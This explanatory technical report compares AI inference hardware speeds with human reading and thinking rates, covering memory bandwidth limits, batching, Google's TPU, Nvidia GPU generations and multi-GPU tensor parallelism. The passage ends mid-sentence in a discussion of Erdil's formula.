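# Faster AI Chips and Neural Networks That Run at Superhuman Speed

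## What it means for a neural network to run faster than a person

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first built to draw video games. Patel and Singh estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Google, Amazon and younger companies such as Groq and Cerebras design competing chips. Networks running on some of these chips now write text many times faster than anyone can read it, which has contributed to an expectation that networks will also reason and work at many times human speed.

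### Weights, layers and tokens

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. The most relevant networks here are large language models, which process text as tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word and comes from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 250,000 tokens.

Each token enters the model as a list of a few thousand numbers and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which usually holds most of the weights, transforms the token's own numbers. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.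 The example below is Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and about 70 billion weights.

The weights come from training. A computer runs forward passes over enormous amounts of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. This takes weeks for a large model. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights frozen, and is the stage that matters when comparing a model answering a question with a person answering it.

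### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, and different things limit their speed. During prefill the model reads the prompt. All of its tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them side by side, and its arithmetic units stay busy. During decode the model writes the answer, and there each token depends on the one before it. The chip must finish one forward pass before it can start the next. (Speculative decoding loosens this a little: a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.)

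Attention adds a second burden to decode. For every token, each layer computes a "key", which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is, and a "value", the content they take from it. A new token compares its own "query" with every earlier key and then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. Recomputing all those keys and values for each new token would waste a great deal of work, so the system stores them in a KV cache and rereads the whole cache at every step. Patel and Singh give its size as

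2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. For Llama 3 70B that comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or about 164,000 numbers per token of text. At two bytes per number the cache takes 1.3 GB after 4,096 tokens (a long article) and 43 GB after 128,000 tokens (a long book).

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) distinguishes two delays that users experience, time-to-first-token and time-to-completion. For an ordinary chatbot, prefill accounts for most of the time-to-first-token. Reasoning models write a long run of "thought" tokens before they address the user, so decode adds to that delay as well.

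### How many bits a weight needs

A computer can store each weight at different levels of precision. Sixteen bits (two bytes) can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16, usually with a scale factor shared by a group of neighbouring weights. Quantisation means rounding a trained model's weights so that they fit in fewer bits. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4.

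Rounding loses information, though often less than one might expect. According to Patel and Singh, the widely used method GPTQ reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and another method, AWQ, protects the small fraction of weights that matter most. The intermediate results passed between layers are harder to round. In models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of these results are about a hundred times larger than the rest, and a coarse 8-bit scale wide enough to cover them leaves little resolution for the others.

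### The ceiling that memory sets

The simplest limit on decode speed needs one division. To write a token, the processor has to read every weight from memory once. The weights do not fit in the small, fast caches on a GPU, which hold tens of megabytes, so they have to travel again for the next token. This gives

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from its memory. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, reads 3.35 TB per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Llama 3 70B at 16 bits needs 140 GB per token. That takes 42 milliseconds, so the ceiling is about 24 tokens per second. At 8 bits it rises to 48, and at 4 bits to 96.

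The 16-bit figure is hypothetical because the model would not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. The 4-bit version does fit, but common 4-bit formats use about 4.5 bits per weight including scale factors, which lowers the ceiling to about 85.

Arithmetic accounts for very little of the time needed to generate a token for one user. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about 140 billion operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, while fetching the 8-bit weights from memory takes 21 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

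Well-written software gets close to the maximum speed. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an engineer's account of writing a fast inference program, calculates the limit for Mistral 7B, a model ten times smaller, on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090. Reading the 14.2 GB of weights should take 14.1 milliseconds, and the program took 15.4, which is about 90% of the possible speed. Another program, llama.cpp, reached 82% on the same card at 16 bits but only 58% at 4.5 bits, so quantisation can speed up a model by less than the reduction in its size suggests. Larger GPUs are harder to use at full speed, and the engineer measured about 75% on an H100 with a different model.

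Each step also reads the KV cache, which can be large in a long conversation. At 4 bits per weight, with 128,000 tokens of context in a 16-bit cache, each step reads 78 GB instead of 35, which lowers the ceiling from 96 tokens per second to 43. Most recent large models use a mixture of experts, which raises the ceiling because each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, so its ceiling on an H100 at 8 bits is about 260 tokens per second, compared with 72 for a conventional model of the same total size.

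### One user or many

Operators rarely run a GPU for one person at a time, because fetching the weights takes as long for one request as for a hundred. Serving requests together is like filling an airport shuttle bus. If the drive into town takes 30 minutes and each passenger's stop adds half a minute, the trip takes 30.5 minutes with one passenger and 40 minutes with 20. Everybody travels more slowly on the fuller bus, but the driver delivers about 30 people an hour instead of two.

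The drive corresponds to reading the weights and the stops to reading each user's KV cache, which other users can't share. Per-user speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives during decode. Aggregate throughput is the total tokens per second the machine produces for all users, and the batch is the set of requests it processes at the same time. *How fast can an LLM go*, an online calculator with commentary, works out the ideal case for a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits on two H100s, treating their memory as one pool and ignoring communication time between the chips. Its example has 64 users with an average context of 1,536 tokens. The same formula gives the other two rows.

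| Users in the batch | Time per step | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Aggregate throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 |
| 64 | 12.8 ms | 78 | 5,018 |
| 256 | 20.0 ms | 50 | about 12,800 |

Going from one user to 256 cuts each user's speed by nearly half but multiplies the machine's total output by more than 130. Near 300 tokens per step, the arithmetic units become the bottleneck, and larger batches then slow every user without adding much output. An advertised figure in tokens per second means little unless the reader knows whether it measures the speed each user gets or the machine's total output.

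These are ideal numbers. Most configurations of real systems in the InferenceMAX benchmarks reach 20–50% of them, according to the same calculator. With 64 users on the machine, a 1,024-token answer to a prompt of equal length would ideally take 13 seconds, but at 20–50% efficiency it would take roughly 26 to 65 seconds.

### How fast are people?

Dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second, since a minute has 60 seconds and a token is about three-quarters of a word. The best evidence on reading speed is *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Older textbooks commonly gave 300. The paper also quotes a rough estimate of why the figure is not much higher. The eye stops about four times a second and sees seven or eight letters clearly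 each time, which works out to about 280 words per minute.

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, by Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, reports an online typing test of 168,000 volunteers. Most people type 30 to 60 words per minute and some exceed 120, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Source |
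|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, most people | 30–60 | 0.7–1.3 | Aalto University |
| Typing, very fast | 120 | 2.7 | Aalto University |
| Audiobook narration | 140–180 | 3.1–4.0 | Brysbaert |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, range for most adults | 175–300 | 3.9–6.7 | Brysbaert |
| Severe loss of comprehension | above 1,000 | above 22 | Brysbaert |

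By this measure, the notional H100 generates text at 24 tokens per second, which is more than four times as fast as people read and slightly faster than anyone could follow.

Comparing a model's decode speed with human reading or typing speed has several weaknesses. Reading speed varies widely, from 129 to 878 words per minute with a mean of 252 among the 94 Dutch speakers timed in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023). The number of tokens per word also changes with the language and the kind of text. A more serious problem is that decode speed measures output, so reading speed is not its human equivalent. Reading speed sets the point at which faster text stops being useful to someone who reads along. The model does its own reading in prefill, where the two idealised H100s process a 1,024-token prompt in 37 milliseconds. An average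 reader would need more than three minutes, about 5,000 times as long. Typing speed does measure output, but typists in these tests copy text, so the result leaves out the time it takes to think of something to write.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) tries to measure the speed of everything people do, and estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task. A bit here is one yes-or-no distinction that affects the outcome, so how hard a typist strikes a key does not count. A typist working at 120 words, or 600 characters, a minute produces about 10 bits per second, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded identifies one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits, in about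 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second.

If a token is three-quarters of a word, a word is five characters, and a character carries one bit, then a token carries 3.75 bits. The estimate of 10 bits per second then equals 2.7 tokens per second, the rate of a fast typist, so it adds little to the typing test. By the same conversion, the H100's 24 tokens per second would be 90 bits per second. Zheng and Meister expect machines with "cognition at kilobits/s", and one kilobit per second would be roughly 270 tokens per second.

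The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Part of the spread comes from the method of counting. Speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but reject it for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information throughput; *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises their objection. The objection matters little for comparisons with a language model, since writing and reasoning are deliberate, but it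 would matter a lot for a robot that has to catch a ball.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) raises a different doubt. All the estimates come from people using an ordinary body to do a fixed task, so they may reflect the limits of the body and the task rather than the speed of thought. Zheng and Meister partly answer this by noting that blindfolded cubers spend about as long taking in the cube as turning it, which would be odd if slow hands were holding back their thinking.

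A neuron in the cortex fires a few times per second on average, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times. Some forecasts of very fast AI build on this contrast. It is the most dramatic comparison between brains and chips but the least usable, because a spike is not a step of reasoning and nobody knows how many spikes a thought takes. Zheng and Meister estimate that each spike carries about two bits, so a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does. The slowness of single cells therefore does not by itself explain why human behaviour is slow.

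Zheng and Meister think people are slow largely because they pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that this slowness would be less puzzling if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that why they can't is a mystery. A person therefore has an equivalent of per-user speed but not of aggregate throughput, so comparing one reader with a data centre's total output is misleading.

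### Three claims under one name

"Superhuman speed" can mean faster output, faster reasoning or work finished sooner, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

Faster output is the easiest kind of superhuman speed to establish, since it requires only counting tokens and timing them. Ordinary GPUs reached it some time ago. At 50 tokens per second, the slowest case in the batching table, the model writes nine times as fast as people read and about 19 times as fast as a very quick typist. These comparisons don't take the quality of the text into account.

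Faster reasoning means reaching an answer of the same quality in less time, which depends on both how many tokens the model generates per second and how many it needs. Suppose a person solves a puzzle in one minute, and a reasoning model needs 6,000 tokens of thought to do equally well. At 96 tokens per second, the model takes about 62 seconds, roughly as long as the person, even though it writes 18 times faster than people read. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes six seconds. The comparison is meaningful only if quality stays fixed, and many ways of raising speed can lower it, such as using a smaller model, coarser weights or a shorter chain of thought. Anyone claiming that one chip is faster than another should also say whether both ran the same model at the same precision.

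Most people care about how soon the work is finished, which depends on much besides the model. Suppose a programming job takes an hour, with 40 minutes for the model to write code and 20 minutes for running tests and waiting for a colleague's approval. A chip that makes the model ten times faster cuts the job to 24 minutes, making it 2.5 times faster overall. An infinitely fast chip would cut it to 20 minutes. Some jobs escape this limit because they split into independent parts, such as translating a thousand separate letters. A slow machine that translates many letters at once can finish before a fast machine that translates them one by one.

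## Google's TPU and Nvidia's GPUs, which sped up while clock speeds stood still

A processor's clock is a signal that ticks up to several billion times a second, and the processor's circuits take one step per tick. Until the early 2000s, a faster clock was the simplest way to speed up almost any program. Over the past decade, AI chips became hundreds of times faster at neural-network arithmetic while their clock speeds hardly changed, because designers fitted more arithmetic into each tick. Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model generates text, rose much less.

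### Why clocks stopped rising

Between Intel's 386 of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003, clock frequency rose 200-fold and performance about 1,000-fold, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). The remaining factor of five came largely from executing more instructions per clock cycle. Performance improved 52% a year over that period, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018).

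Shrinking transistors paid for the faster clocks. The power that a chip spends on switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance measures how much charge the circuits have to move each time they switch. A rule from 1974, known as Dennard scaling, describes what happens when engineers make every transistor 30% smaller in each direction. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, capacitance and voltage both drop by 30%, and the clock can run about 43% faster. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half, of its former power, so the doubled number of transistors gives off no more heat than before.

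The rule works only if the voltage keeps falling fast enough, and it stopped doing so. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistor requires lowering the threshold too, and a low threshold lets current leak even when the transistor is off. *Trends in Processor Architecture* estimates that supply voltage fell by about 15% per generation instead of 30%. At that rate, each new generation gives off about 45% more heat per square millimetre if the clock keeps rising at the old pace.

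*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to around 2006 and puts the practical limit on processor clock speeds near 4 GHz. Intel ran into the problem in 2004, when it abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor that would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, two slow cores can do the work of one fast core with less energy. If halving the clock lets the voltage drop by 20%, two half-speed cores use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8², or 64%, of the power of one full-speed core. But the program has to split into parts that can run at the same time. If 1% of it must run in sequence, 64 cores make it at most 39 times faster.

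In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson (2018) report that performance on ordinary programs grew by 60% a year in the 1980s, a rate that doubles it in about 18 months. Single-core performance grew by only 3% in 2017, and at that rate doubling takes 23 years. They proposed hardware designed for one domain of work. Neural networks were an obvious candidate because they consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the products, in an order the designer knows in advance.

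Clock speeds leveled off less abruptly for GPUs than for CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software). GPUs started from much lower clock speeds, which were still rising as transistors shrank in product data up to 2019, according to *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019).

### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. It therefore designed a chip for running trained networks, and continued to buy GPUs for training. The chip, known as the TPU, went from design to deployment in 15 months and entered service in 2015 (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

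At its centre is a grid of 256 × 256, or 65,536, small circuits. On every tick, each one multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which counts as two operations. The clock runs at 700 MHz, so the peak rate is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

The Intel server CPU that Google used for comparison ran at 2.3 GHz, more than three times the TPU's clock, but its 18 cores together peaked at 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 1,100 operations per tick, compared with 131,000 for the TPU.

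Low precision helped limit the grid's size and energy use, because an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The TPU also omits the caches, branch predictors and other machinery that a CPU uses to anticipate what an unfamiliar program will do next. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip, arithmetic 30% and data buffers 37%.

The grid also reduces memory reads, which matters because fetching a number from a large on-chip memory uses much more power than multiplying it. The weights stay in place while the inputs enter at the left and move one cell to the right on each clock cycle, so a single read supplies 256 multiplications. Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array.

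Jouppi and colleagues timed six of Google's production networks, which represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference at the time. On average, weighted by how often Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card. The unweighted geometric means were 14.5 and 13.2. The TPU's speed ranged from 1.2 to 71 times the CPU's, depending on the network. Google was measuring its own chip, and it ran the K80 without its faster "Boost" clock because of the extra power and cooling it would have required. The six networks were also tiny by today's standards, at 5 to 100 million weights, and none was a modern language model.

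Part of the TPU's lead came from a limit on response time. The developers of one network required 99% of requests to finish within about 7 milliseconds, which restricted how many requests each chip could batch together.

| Chip | Batch | 99% of requests finish within | Requests per second | Share of the chip's best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 | 42% |
| Nvidia K80 (one chip) | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 | 37% |
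| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 | 80% |

The CPU could handle 13,194 requests per second with a batch of 64, but then the slowest 1% took more than 21 milliseconds. The TPU could serve large batches without missing the deadline because its execution was simple and predictable. Google's engineers had expected services to tolerate longer waits in exchange for higher throughput, and the strong demand for quick responses surprised them.

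The TPU rarely came close to its peak of 92 trillion operations per second. Its weight memory delivered only 34 GB per second, so the grid spent an average of 43% of its time waiting for weights. One network reached 86 trillion because it reused each weight many times, but another reached only 3.7 trillion, or 4% of the peak.

Jouppi and colleagues then used a performance model to estimate what would have improved the chip. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the six networks run three times as fast on average, while quadrupling the clock speed did almost nothing for the four networks limited by bandwidth. Doubling each side of the grid made performance slightly worse. Giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would have made it 2.6 times as fast by geometric mean, or 3.9 times as fast when the networks were weighted by use, before counting time spent exchanging data with the host computer.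 Google's later TPUs use HBM, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs do. The seventh generation, Ironwood, came out in November 2025, according to Patel and Singh.

### Nvidia's GPUs from the P100 to Rubin

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs followed a similar path, although they remained programmable for many kinds of work. The rates in the table below are theoretical peaks from Nvidia's specifications, which no real program sustains. The K80 row is for one of the card's two chips as Google ran it. The last column, arithmetic speed divided by memory speed, is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one weight.

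| GPU | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | Rate at lowest precision listed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per weight read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (2014) | 0.56 | – | 2.8 (32-bit) | 0.16 | 70 |
| P100 (2016) | 1.48 | 21 | 21 (16-bit) | 0.73 | 58 |
| V100 (2017) | 1.53 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.90 | 280 |
| A100 (2020, 80 GB) | 1.41 | 312 | 624 (8-bit) | 2.0 | 310 |
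| H100 (2022) | 1.8–2.0 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 | 590 |
| Blackwell (2024) | not listed | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 8.0 | 625 |
| Rubin (2026) | not listed | 4,000 | 25,000 (4-bit) | 22 | 570 |

From the P100 to the H100, the clock speed rose by about a third at most, while the 16-bit rate rose by a factor of 47. The clearest example of how this happened is the V100, which ran at nearly the same clock speed as the P100 and had about 40% more transistors, but did six times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia had added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, much as the TPU's grid does. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises twice as much Tensor Core throughput per clock tick as for Blackwell. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and Rubin's cores take in twice as many of those products at a time.

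Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops for Rubin, or 50,000 trillion operations per second, which is twice the figure in the table. This counts operations the chip can skip because of sparsity (zeros in the data). In one use Nvidia describes, Rubin keeps only two of every four attention scores and skips the arithmetic for the others. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives 25 petaflops without sparsity. It also gives 35 petaflops for training in the same 4-bit format, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 25 unless that rate also relies on some skipping.

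HWCooling disputes Nvidia's claim that Rubin is up to five times as fast as Blackwell. Nvidia rated Blackwell at 20 petaflops, also with sparsity, so Rubin's rating is 2.5 times as high on the same basis. HWCooling suspects that Nvidia compared both of Rubin's chips with only one of Blackwell's two. Nvidia would also get a factor of five by comparing Rubin's speed with sparsity to Blackwell's speed without it.

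### Where the gains came from

Rubin performs 50,000 trillion operations per second, 400 times the V100's 125 trillion. Public specifications allow a rough breakdown of this increase.

| Source of the gain, V100 to Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger package: two full-size chips joined together, where the V100 had one | about 2 |
| Better manufacturing: more transistors per square millimetre | about 8 |
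| More 16-bit arithmetic for each transistor | about 2 |
| Lower precision: 4-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones | 6.25 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

The factors in the first three rows multiply to 32, which is the gain at unchanged 16-bit precision. The V100 had 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, and Rubin has 336 billion on two chips of roughly 800 square millimetres each. Such chips are close to the largest that manufacturing equipment can print, so a bigger GPU now needs more chips in the package. Nvidia doesn't list Rubin's clock speed, so the third row might include some increase in it.

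Manufacturing and packaging account for most of the 16-bit gain, and for nearly all of it between Blackwell and Rubin, where the 16-bit rate rose by about 60% and the number of transistors by about 62%, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

The factors in the last two rows multiply to 12.5, but these gains depend on what the model can tolerate. A network that loses accuracy at 4 bits, or whose values can't be discarded, gets little or nothing from them. The move to lower precision has also not helped scientific simulation, which commonly uses 64-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at only 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and HWCooling points out that this is slower than the four-year-old Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia offers a software method that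 uses the Tensor Cores to reach 200 trillion, but HWCooling does not regard it as a full substitute.

### The memory wall

Engineers call the gap between arithmetic and memory speed the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 arithmetic speed grew 80-fold, or 55% a year, while memory speed grew 17-fold, or 33% a year. They expect the gap to keep widening.

This comparison is hard to extend because it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use and which Rubin does more slowly than Hopper. The last column of the GPU table is more relevant to language models because it adjusts for the smaller size of low-precision weights. By that measure, the imbalance grew tenfold from the P100 to the H100 and has stayed about level since, at 570 to 625 operations per weight. It has stayed level largely because of Rubin's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would also raise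 the earlier one-user ceiling for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits from 24 tokens per second to about 157.

The ratio has levelled off, but at this level a GPU still needs a batch of roughly 300 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, as in the earlier batching example.

Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. In Patel and Singh's representative figures for an old manufacturing process, reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes a few picojoules. HBM uses less energy per read. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of the newest generation, HBM4, uses 40 watts to deliver 1,638 GB per second. That is about 195 picojoules per 64 bits, still dozens of times the energy of the arithmetic.

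Nvidia's added bandwidth is expensive. From the V100 to Rubin, the number of HBM stacks beside the processor doubled from four to eight, the number of data connections per stack doubled to 2,048, and each connection became about six times as fast. Taller stacks and denser memory chips are harder to manufacture and package. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025. Their source is a Citi analysis from 2024, so the 2025 figures must have been forecasts.

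By contrast, the price of DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers, fell between 2022 and 2025 to 0.54 of its starting level per gigabyte and 0.45 per unit of bandwidth. All memory prices surged in 2026 with unexpected demand, but Ma and Patterson think the two trends will continue to diverge in the long run. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that the shortage of HBM will last until at least the end of 2027.

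Memory chips are also improving more slowly. Quadrupling a chip's capacity used to take three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits reached in 2014 will take more than ten. Designers can avoid HBM by keeping the model in on-chip SRAM, as Groq and Cerebras initially did, but large models became too big to fit.

### Four proposed remedies

Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google DeepMind, propose four directions for research. Their numbers are mostly rough estimates for early-stage hardware. The two researchers also call for a simulator that others could use to test such designs.

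High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, the way manufacturers stack HBM. It would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar speed, so a giant model could fit on far fewer processors. Ma and Patterson compare a 512 GB flash stack with a 48 GB HBM4 stack, both delivering 1,638 GB per second.

However, flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights and reference documents, which rarely change, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token. Each flash read takes microseconds, compared with less than a tenth of a microsecond for HBM, and fetches at least 4,096 bytes. A flash stack also uses up to twice as much power as an HBM stack. Because it holds more data but has no more bandwidth, reading all of it would take 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.03 for the HBM stack. The extra capacity would therefore be most useful for mixture-of-experts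 models, which read only a small part of their weights for each token.

Processing near memory means placing a processor close to the memory so that it can read data faster and with less energy. The most extreme version puts small processors on the memory chips and offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson think this version is impractical for large models in data centres, because software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. Llama 3 70B at 8 bits would need more than a thousand pieces. Manufacturing methods designed for memory also produce slow processors that use a lot of power.

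They prefer to put the processor on a separate chip next to the memory. The same model can then be split into three to five pieces of 16 to 32 GB each, and each chip can use the manufacturing process that suits it. The gain is smaller, though, at two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.

**Stacking memory and processor in three dimensions** is a form of processing near memory. In today's GPUs, the connections to memory run through the edge of the processor, so the length of that edge limits their number. Placing memory directly above or below the processor lets connections run through the whole face of the chip. The simpler design puts processing circuits into the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged and cuts power by a factor of two to three. Custom designs could also raise bandwidth.

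A stack of chips has less surface for removing heat than chips lying side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which slows decode only slightly because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. The processor and the memory also have to fit each other exactly, so the industry may need to agree on a standard connection.

**Faster communication between chips.** Engineers built the networks that link AI chips mainly for training, which moves large amounts of data and tolerates some delay. Decode sends small messages very often, so delay matters more than link capacity. Ma and Patterson suggest network layouts that route messages through fewer switches, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that store small incoming messages directly in on-chip memory.

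Layouts with fewer steps may offer less bandwidth, which would make them less suitable for training. Another proposal is to stop waiting for a late message after a set time and substitute an earlier result or made-up data. This shortens the delay but could make the answer worse, and it works only for models that can tolerate the error.

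## One large model spread over many GPUs

The limit of about 24 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits applies to a single H100. Operators get past it by dividing the weights among several GPUs. Each GPU reads only its own share, so eight GPUs read the whole model in an eighth of the time. But they also have to combine partial results hundreds of times per token. The time this takes does not shrink as the group grows, and past a certain size, adding another GPU slows generation.

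Two studies from 2025 give different maximum speeds for Llama 3 70B on the best group of GPUs: 234 and about 2,100 tokens per second per user. Their formulas are nearly the same, and most of the ninefold gap comes from the values they use for the time a group of GPUs needs to add up its partial results.

### Pipeline parallelism and tensor parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU consecutive layers of the model. With Llama 3 70B on two H100s, the first GPU might hold layers 1 to 40 and the second layers 41 to 80. A token spends 21 milliseconds in each, so it still takes 42 milliseconds. While the second GPU finishes one user's token, the first can start on another user's. This doubles the pair's throughput but does not make generation faster for each user.

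Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices of every layer across the GPUs. With two GPUs, both read their halves at the same time, so reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds in total and a single answer arrives sooner.

Neither GPU ends up with a complete result, because each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. Suppose one output is 2×1 + 1×5 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 17, and each GPU holds two of the four weights. One GPU computes 7 and the other 10, and neither can go on until it has the total. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the partial results and gives every GPU the sum. The time that GPUs spend waiting for these exchanges is called the synchronisation delay.

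*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) counts two all-reduces in every layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which makes 160 per token for Llama 3 70B. When few users share the machine, the messages are only 4 to 32 KB, so the bandwidth between GPUs hardly matters. Most of the time spent on each all-reduce is fixed overhead, such as starting the exchange and checking that every GPU is ready.

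Pipeline parallelism remains useful when a model doesn't fit into the available memory. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks this is rarely a reason to use it on Nvidia hardware. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) points out that reading the full 80 GB of an H100's memory takes about 24 milliseconds. A system that generates more than about 41 tokens per second therefore has no time to read everything its memory could hold between tokens, and more capacity would not make it faster. To serve more users, an operator can run several separate copies of the model, which don't have to communicate. Chips with very little memory, most famously Groq's, are the exception.

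### Erdil's formula for the fastest group

Matrix multiplications split very well on paper. If communication were instant, an operator could quadruple a model's speed for each doubling of the cost per token, by using eight times as many GPUs, as Jacob Steinhardt had observed in 2022. Erdil wanted to know why nobody serves models at the speeds this implies. His answer is the synchronisation delay, and a simple version of his model shows how it works:

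time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + (p × W) ÷ (N × B)

The symbols, with their values for Llama 3 70B on H100s, are:

- N, the number of GPUs
- L, the number of layers (80)
- r, the number of all-reduces per layer that must happen one after another (4)
- h, the time a message takes to hop from one GPU to the next (1 microsecond)
- p, the number of bytes per weight (2)
- W, the number of weights (70 billion)
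- B, the memory bandwidth of one GPU (3.3 TB per second)

The right-hand term is the time needed to read the weights. It is the single-chip ceiling from before, divided by the number of GPUs.

The left-hand term is the synchronisation delay. Erdil pictures the GPUs in a ring, where partial sums travel around once to be added up and the totals travel around again so that every GPU has them. With R GPUs in the ring, this takes 2 × (R − 1) hops. In a large group it is more efficient to slice each weight matrix both lengthwise and crosswise, so that only about √N of the GPUs take part in each all-reduce. With 16 GPUs, each ring has four members and each all-reduce takes six hops. Slicing in both directions also makes r 4 instead of 2, because each of the four successive matrix multiplications in a layer needs its own all-reduce: one for the queries, keys and values, one after attention, and two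 in the feed-forward block.

Erdil's formula also has a term for arithmetic, but it matters only for batches larger than about 300 requests, where an H100's arithmetic units become the bottleneck.

Adding GPUs makes the reading term smaller and the synchronisation term larger. The total is lowest where the two change at equal and opposite rates, which is at

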